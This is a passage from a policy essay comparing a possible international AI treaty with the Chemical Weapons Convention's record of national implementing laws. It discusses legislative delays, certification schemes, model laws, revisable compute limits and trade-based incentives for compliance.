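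Another proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pays more attention to domestic regulation, though it is not a treaty text. National systems would require risk assessments, approval before the largest training runs, usage reports and audits of data centres. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these systems. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips, which would give them a reason to do the domestic work. The Chemical Weapons Convention never gave states without a chemical industry such a reason.

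A treaty could also require the domestic body to be independent, as the Council of Europe and the EU do. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would not work in China because regulators there cannot act against powerful state bodies or the businesses those bodies support. Article IX of MIRI's draft does not require independence. That may make it easier for China to sign, but a Chinese agency could then penalise a favoured company only if the government allowed it.

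In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The appeal does not mention a monitoring body in each country. Neither the United States nor China signed it, and Uuk reports that the US government opposes international regulation of AI. The signatories included Iceland's prime minister, Bahrain's foreign minister and Kenya's president, whose countries all lacked a complete chemical weapons law in July 2025.

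## What the chemical record suggests for an AI treaty

Suppose 193 countries join an AI treaty on the day it takes effect, in January 2028, and each must set up a monitoring office and pass a law giving the office its powers. If they move as fast as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did, their progress will look like this.

| Time since the treaty took effect | Date | With an office | With a complete law | Without a complete law |
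|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6½ years | Mid-2034 | 158 (82%) | 64 (33%) | 129 |
| 10 years | Spring 2038 | 183 (95%) | 82 (42%) | 111 |
| 28 years | Spring 2056 | 192 (99%) | 130 (67%) | 63 |

The first two rows use the OPCW's percentages for October 2003 and August 2007. The last row uses the OPCW's figures for July 2025, which rest on a different test of a complete law that the parties adopted in 2013. Applying these numbers to AI is an inference that nobody at the OPCW has made. It assumes that governments would get similar help and face similar pressure, that an AI law is about as hard to pass as a chemical weapons law, and that governments describe their laws accurately.

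The least realistic assumption is that every country joins on the first day. Of the 154 parties in 2003, 34 had joined after November 1998. If all 51 complete laws belonged to the other 120, then 43% of the countries with about five years' membership had one, and the first row should show 82 laws instead of 64. But 39 of today's parties had not joined by 2003, and many of them had few means to legislate. If none of them would have passed a complete law in time, the first row should show 51. Even the highest of these estimates leaves 111 countries without a complete law in 2034.

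AI moves much faster than this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and gives about four months as the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A company building at that speed could finish 19, one after another, before a third of the countries had their laws. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Between three and 13 of those cycles would pass by mid-2034.

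### Which late countries would matter

Most of the 129 countries without a law in 2034 would have little to monitor at first. Only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres in 2025, and fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The chemical record is also reassuring, because every party to the convention that declares plants for scheduled chemicals now has the minimum set of laws.

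Some of these countries were late with their laws, though. The American act came 18 months after the Convention took effect, and India's took eight years. Countries may not have that long under an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing more advanced AI on its own, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That developer would probably be in a rich country with good lawyers, so a treaty could fail because two or three capable countries were late with their laws, even if delays in a hundred others made no difference.

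Falling costs would increase the number of countries that matter, but the costs of training and running a model work differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so any fixed limit on training goes out of date. Developers may not even need a large building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but a regulator who looks only for big data centres would miss such training.

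Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) concludes that firms and states around the world can use even the most advanced systems once they have access to the trained model. A country that could never train such a model could therefore host copies of one. *Beyond Training* (2026), which deals with rules for running models, adds that governments can see use that crosses borders only if they pool their information. A treaty limited to training therefore needs working laws in a few dozen countries at first, while one that also controls use needs them almost everywhere.

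Developers could also move their work to places with fewer rules. The United Nations University warns that companies might do this if they find safety audits too burdensome, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that customers of a cloud provider can switch to one in a less regulated country. Neither source reports how many have done so. But a customer can rent computers abroad in an afternoon, which is much easier than moving a chemical works.

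Andersson Sundén and colleagues list other weaknesses of the comparison. They write that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But the Convention also covers thiodiglycol and chlorine, which are weapons or ordinary supplies depending on their purpose, so this difference is smaller than it looks. Pay is a more serious problem, because international inspectors of chemical and nuclear sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most governments would find it even harder than an international body to compete for such people.

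In other ways, an AI treaty would be easier to implement. Ministers may well want to pass an AI law, whereas almost no voter has heard of Article VII. Because so few factories make advanced chips, exporting countries could also refuse to supply a country that has no law, which they could not do with solvents.

Even with political attention, however, setting up an office is still different from passing a law. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) finds the same sequence of offices before laws in American states. A governor's administration can create an inventory of the state's AI systems and an oversight team by itself, but only the legislature can provide for public enforcement or give people a right to sue. An existing office can also compile an inventory as part of its routine work, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal standing, and is useful mainly after someone has been harmed.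 A minister deciding whether to use parliamentary time for a chemical weapons law faces much the same calculation.

### What AI researchers have taken from the Convention

AI researchers who use the Convention as a model have focused mostly on its inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four other security arrangements. The paper's case study of the Convention mentions National Authorities in one sentence, which explains that each member must have one to communicate with the OPCW and ensure compliance through legislation. Its example of non-compliance is Syria. The paper draws five lessons for AI, which concern verification, the balance of power between countries, secrecy, technological change and benefits for members. None is about getting parliaments to act, although the declarations that inspectors verify depend on domestic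 law.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register of chips, production quotas and compulsory declarations of data centres, run by a body like the OPCW. They say countries with little regulatory capacity may need international money or technical support, and that chip tracking could become merely symbolic without credible checks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that no party has ever used the Convention's challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues try to avoid this problem. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, compared with 5% for treaties between two countries. They therefore propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. An unusual reading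 would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They do not discuss Article VII, but in a country without an implementing law, the inspectors may find that nobody has the legal power to open the building.

Other work covers the Convention briefly or not at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists it among the treaties that researchers consult for ideas on military AI. Finke examines how eight other agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, provide for their own ending, but leaves the Convention out. Scher and colleagues come closest to discussing Article VII when they cite the American act of 1998 as a precedent for binding private industry.

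None of these works appears to examine how many parties passed the required laws or how long that took, so most of the proposals below are new inferences from the OPCW's record. Where someone has published a similar idea, their name appears beside the proposal.

### Before a country counts as a member

An AI treaty could refuse to count a country's ratification until it has an office and a law to carry out the treaty. Britain passed its chemical weapons act before the Convention took effect, but nothing obliged other countries to do so. Once they had joined, they could vote, receive assistance and trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, so they had little to gain from legislating. One precedent for a stricter rule is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates exports of arms and sensitive technology. According to Wasil and colleagues, it admits only countries with fully effective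 export controls.

A treaty against dangerous AI aims to include every country, unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, which can therefore be selective. A strict entry test would leave the weakest states outside the treaty with no obligations, and it would delay the treaty if too few countries had passed the required laws.

A compromise would be to grant membership in two steps. The bans would bind a country as soon as it ratified the treaty, but it could vote and buy advanced chips from other members only once its implementing law was in force. A country that wanted neither could still ratify and never pass the law.

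Help with these laws would have to start early, preferably on the day the treaty opens for signature. Governments had a manual to work from and more than four years between the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention and its entry into force, but the European Union did not contribute to the OPCW's assistance until November 2004. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that the least developed regions cannot sustain the results of short-term support, and proposes long-term help with training, regulation and technical standards.

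The OPCW's experience is a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Among the parties that had reported no law in 2005, those that had worked on a draft with the Secretariat since 2003 were hardly more likely to have a complete law twenty years later. But that help consisted largely of comments, courses and visits, which do not keep trained staff in their posts. The ozone treaty's fund, which pays for permanent national offices, is a better model. An AI treaty could pay for, say, three posts in each poor country for ten years, and hold back part of the money until the country passed its law. The treaty would need several large contributors, so that one late payment could not close the offices.

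Negotiators could also attach a model law to the treaty, but this would probably save less time than they hoped, because most of the parties without a chemical weapons law in late 2006 already had a draft. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a study of Nigeria, warns that foreign legal models may work poorly unless governments adapt them to local conditions, and that lawmakers who do not understand AI are unlikely to write effective rules.

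The better argument for a model law is that it would make national laws more consistent. Countries that wrote their own rules on chemical mixtures set very different limits. An annex to an AI treaty could fix the definitions, the reporting thresholds and the powers that every national office must have, and leave courts, penalties and procedures to each country. It would also give the treaty's staff an agreed text for judging whether a country's law was complete.

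### Duties and dates

Since 2013 the OPCW has separated initial from additional measures, so a country with no chemical plants can pass the test without rules for declaring them. An AI treaty could do the same from the start. Every country would ban the forbidden activities, register large purchases of chips and give its national office the power to demand answers. Only countries with large computing facilities would need rules for inspecting them and reporting training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also favours inspecting only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. Inspectors might check a few randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

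However, a country can move from the lower group to the higher one in months. If a company can build a data centre in four months and parliament needs four years to pass a law, the company will have finished long before the rules exist. It might even choose the country for that reason. To prevent this, each country would have to pass the stricter rules at the outset, to take effect only when somebody applies to import enough chips. This would make the first bill longer, but parliament would have to debate it only once.

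The treaty should also set a deadline for passing the national law, which Article VII does not. Deadlines worked well for setting up National Authorities. After the Conference set a new one in 2005, the number of parties without a National Authority fell from 27 to 9 within about a year.

Deadlines did much less to get laws passed. Only 13 more parties had a complete law after the same year. The EU had a similar experience with its AI Act. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that 14 of the 27 members had named no authority by the deadline. With a single final deadline, governments also don't learn that a country is behind until it is too late. A treaty could set separate dates for naming the office, sending a bill to parliament and bringing the law into force. If a country missed the second date, the treaty's staff would know that it needed help a year or two before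 it breached the main duty.

### When an office cannot do the work

Some countries will never have enough engineers to check a training run. Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation monitor firms directly for any state that asks. The state would not have to pay for its own technical agency or keep it up to date, but would still impose any penalties itself. They point to civil aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped the Kyrgyz Republic fix its safety oversight after an audit in 2016. Several small states could also share a regional office. The OPCW offers training and advice, but it does not take over the daily work of a National Authority.

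This solves the shortage of engineers, but parliament still has to pass a law, because foreign monitors need permission to enter a private building and a firm that shuts them out must face a penalty. Governments may also fear that the monitors will pass secrets to rival countries. The law could be perhaps ten pages long instead of Uganda's 250, so a parliament that cannot find time for a long law might still pass it. It would let the organisation's staff inspect, oblige companies to answer them and make obstruction a crime.

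An AI treaty's staff would also need to check whether national offices function. In 2025, 17 countries without a chemical weapons law had a National Authority but did not answer the Secretariat's letter.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates AI oversight bodies on their independence, legal authority and resources. Its scale runs from bodies with no specific powers to those that can investigate and punish without anyone's approval. This scale works well for comparing policies, but an office with excellent powers on paper may have nobody to use them. The treaty's staff would learn more from a practical exercise. They could give each office the serial numbers of ten chips, ask who has them, and record how long the answer takes and whether the companies cooperate.

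Powerful governments would resent being tested, and an office could prepare for the exercise without being good at its ordinary work. Some of that work might also be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often do not publish those rules, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Still, international bodies in other fields do examine governments. Trager and colleagues note that the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, and that the Financial Action Task Force assesses results as well as laws.

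### Limits that change without a new law

If a national law contains a fixed number, such as 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest permitted training run, parliament has to amend the law every time the limit changes. This risks leaving national law out of date. Five years after the 2019 additions to Schedule 1 took effect, 99 parties had either not updated their rules or not told the OPCW that they had. AI limits would need to change far more often. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise them, and lower the limit when a new model reaches a given standard with less computing power than earlier ones needed. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its computing threshold without full parliamentary approval.

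National laws could refer to whatever limit the treaty currently sets, as Uganda's act does with the Convention and its amendments. But foreign officials could then in effect make a legal activity a crime by changing the limit, which some countries' constitutions might forbid. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, those officials would at first answer only to the United States and China.

A notice period would partly answer this objection. Each new limit could take effect after 60 days unless a government publicly refused it, and prosecutors could charge only people who knew or should have known about the limit. The treaty would also have to let some changes pass without consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this to block updates to the arrangement's control lists.

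### Consequences agreed in advance

In June 2005, the United States proposed penalties for parties that lacked the laws required by the Chemical Weapons Convention. About two-thirds of the parties would have been at risk, so they were unlikely to vote for the proposal. An AI treaty could settle the question of penalties before any party is late in passing its laws.

Many governments might then refuse to join. India and Iran would not accept even an indirect mention of Article XII in the 2003 plan. Finke adds that unless countries can physically halt one another's AI development, the great powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations, so a written penalty may have little effect on them.

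Yet the same governments accepted the automatic loss of their vote for unpaid contributions, with an exception for failures beyond a country's control. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to countries that have not passed the required law. The exception would protect a country at war, and because the penalty would be automatic, the staff would not need to organise a majority against anyone. A government that had been busy with other matters would have a reason to act, though a weak one if it was a small state that rarely votes.

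### Making trade depend on the regulator

Trager and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive, which they call jurisdictional certification. A group of states would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards. It would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that a country had put the standards into law and that its regulator could enforce them. Under one version, the regulator would license three things:

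- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP
- firms that use more than a set amount of computing power for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 high-grade chips

Certified countries would ban AI-dependent imports from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them chips. Trager and colleagues would require each country to write these trade bans into its own law as a condition of its certificate. Normally someone has to persuade governments to punish an offender, and most would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, the bans would apply by default unless governments organised to prevent them. However, such a strict agreement is harder to start, and could unravel if a country with a large market left.

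Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international standards, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its regulator does not. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims.

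Certification would close the largest gap in Article VII. The Convention's trade bans apply only to countries outside the treaty, so a country can escape them just by joining. Under certification, it would also have to pass a law and show that its national office worked. The scheme would also rely more on national offices than the Convention does, because domestic regulators, not international inspectors, would deal with the most advanced companies. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to keep technical secrets from spreading.

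If countries legislated for an AI treaty no faster than they did for the Convention, 129 of the 193 would still be uncertified after six and a half years, and the certified third would have to restrict trade with the rest. The threat of losing trade would presumably speed up legislation, as the financial grey list has in several countries. But an import ban would matter little to a country that sells no AI products, just as a ban on wildlife trade mattered little to Djibouti. The supply of chips and access to foreign models would matter more to most of the countries with missing laws. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested that future rules might limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it poorly, in which case helping those countries regulate it would also widen their access.

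Software would also be difficult to control, because a customs officer can stop a crate of chips but cannot easily tell whether a spreadsheet program contains a model trained in an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to develop further to deal with this. The power to withhold chips might also not last, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that export controls will weaken if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

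Later work mostly mentions certification without testing it. Wasil and colleagues list it among common proposals for international AI institutions. *Beyond Training* describes shared certification authorities, with each country accepting the others' certificates, as something governments can only build together. The closest case to a real test of the trade condition is in copyright. The European Parliament has called for the EU to bar AI models from its market if their training did not meet EU copyright rules, regardless of where they were trained. The call has no legal force, and *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) treats the ban's compatibility with World Trade Organization rules as an open question.

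Trager, Kreps and Harack's shorter account of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests beginning with a few major players. The chemical record supports this, except that the first group should include the countries that make advanced chips and those that host most of them, because their delays would do the most harm. Other countries could have several years to qualify, and the smallest could do so with a short law and borrowed inspectors. Until they qualify, they could keep buying chips in numbers too small to build a large cluster.
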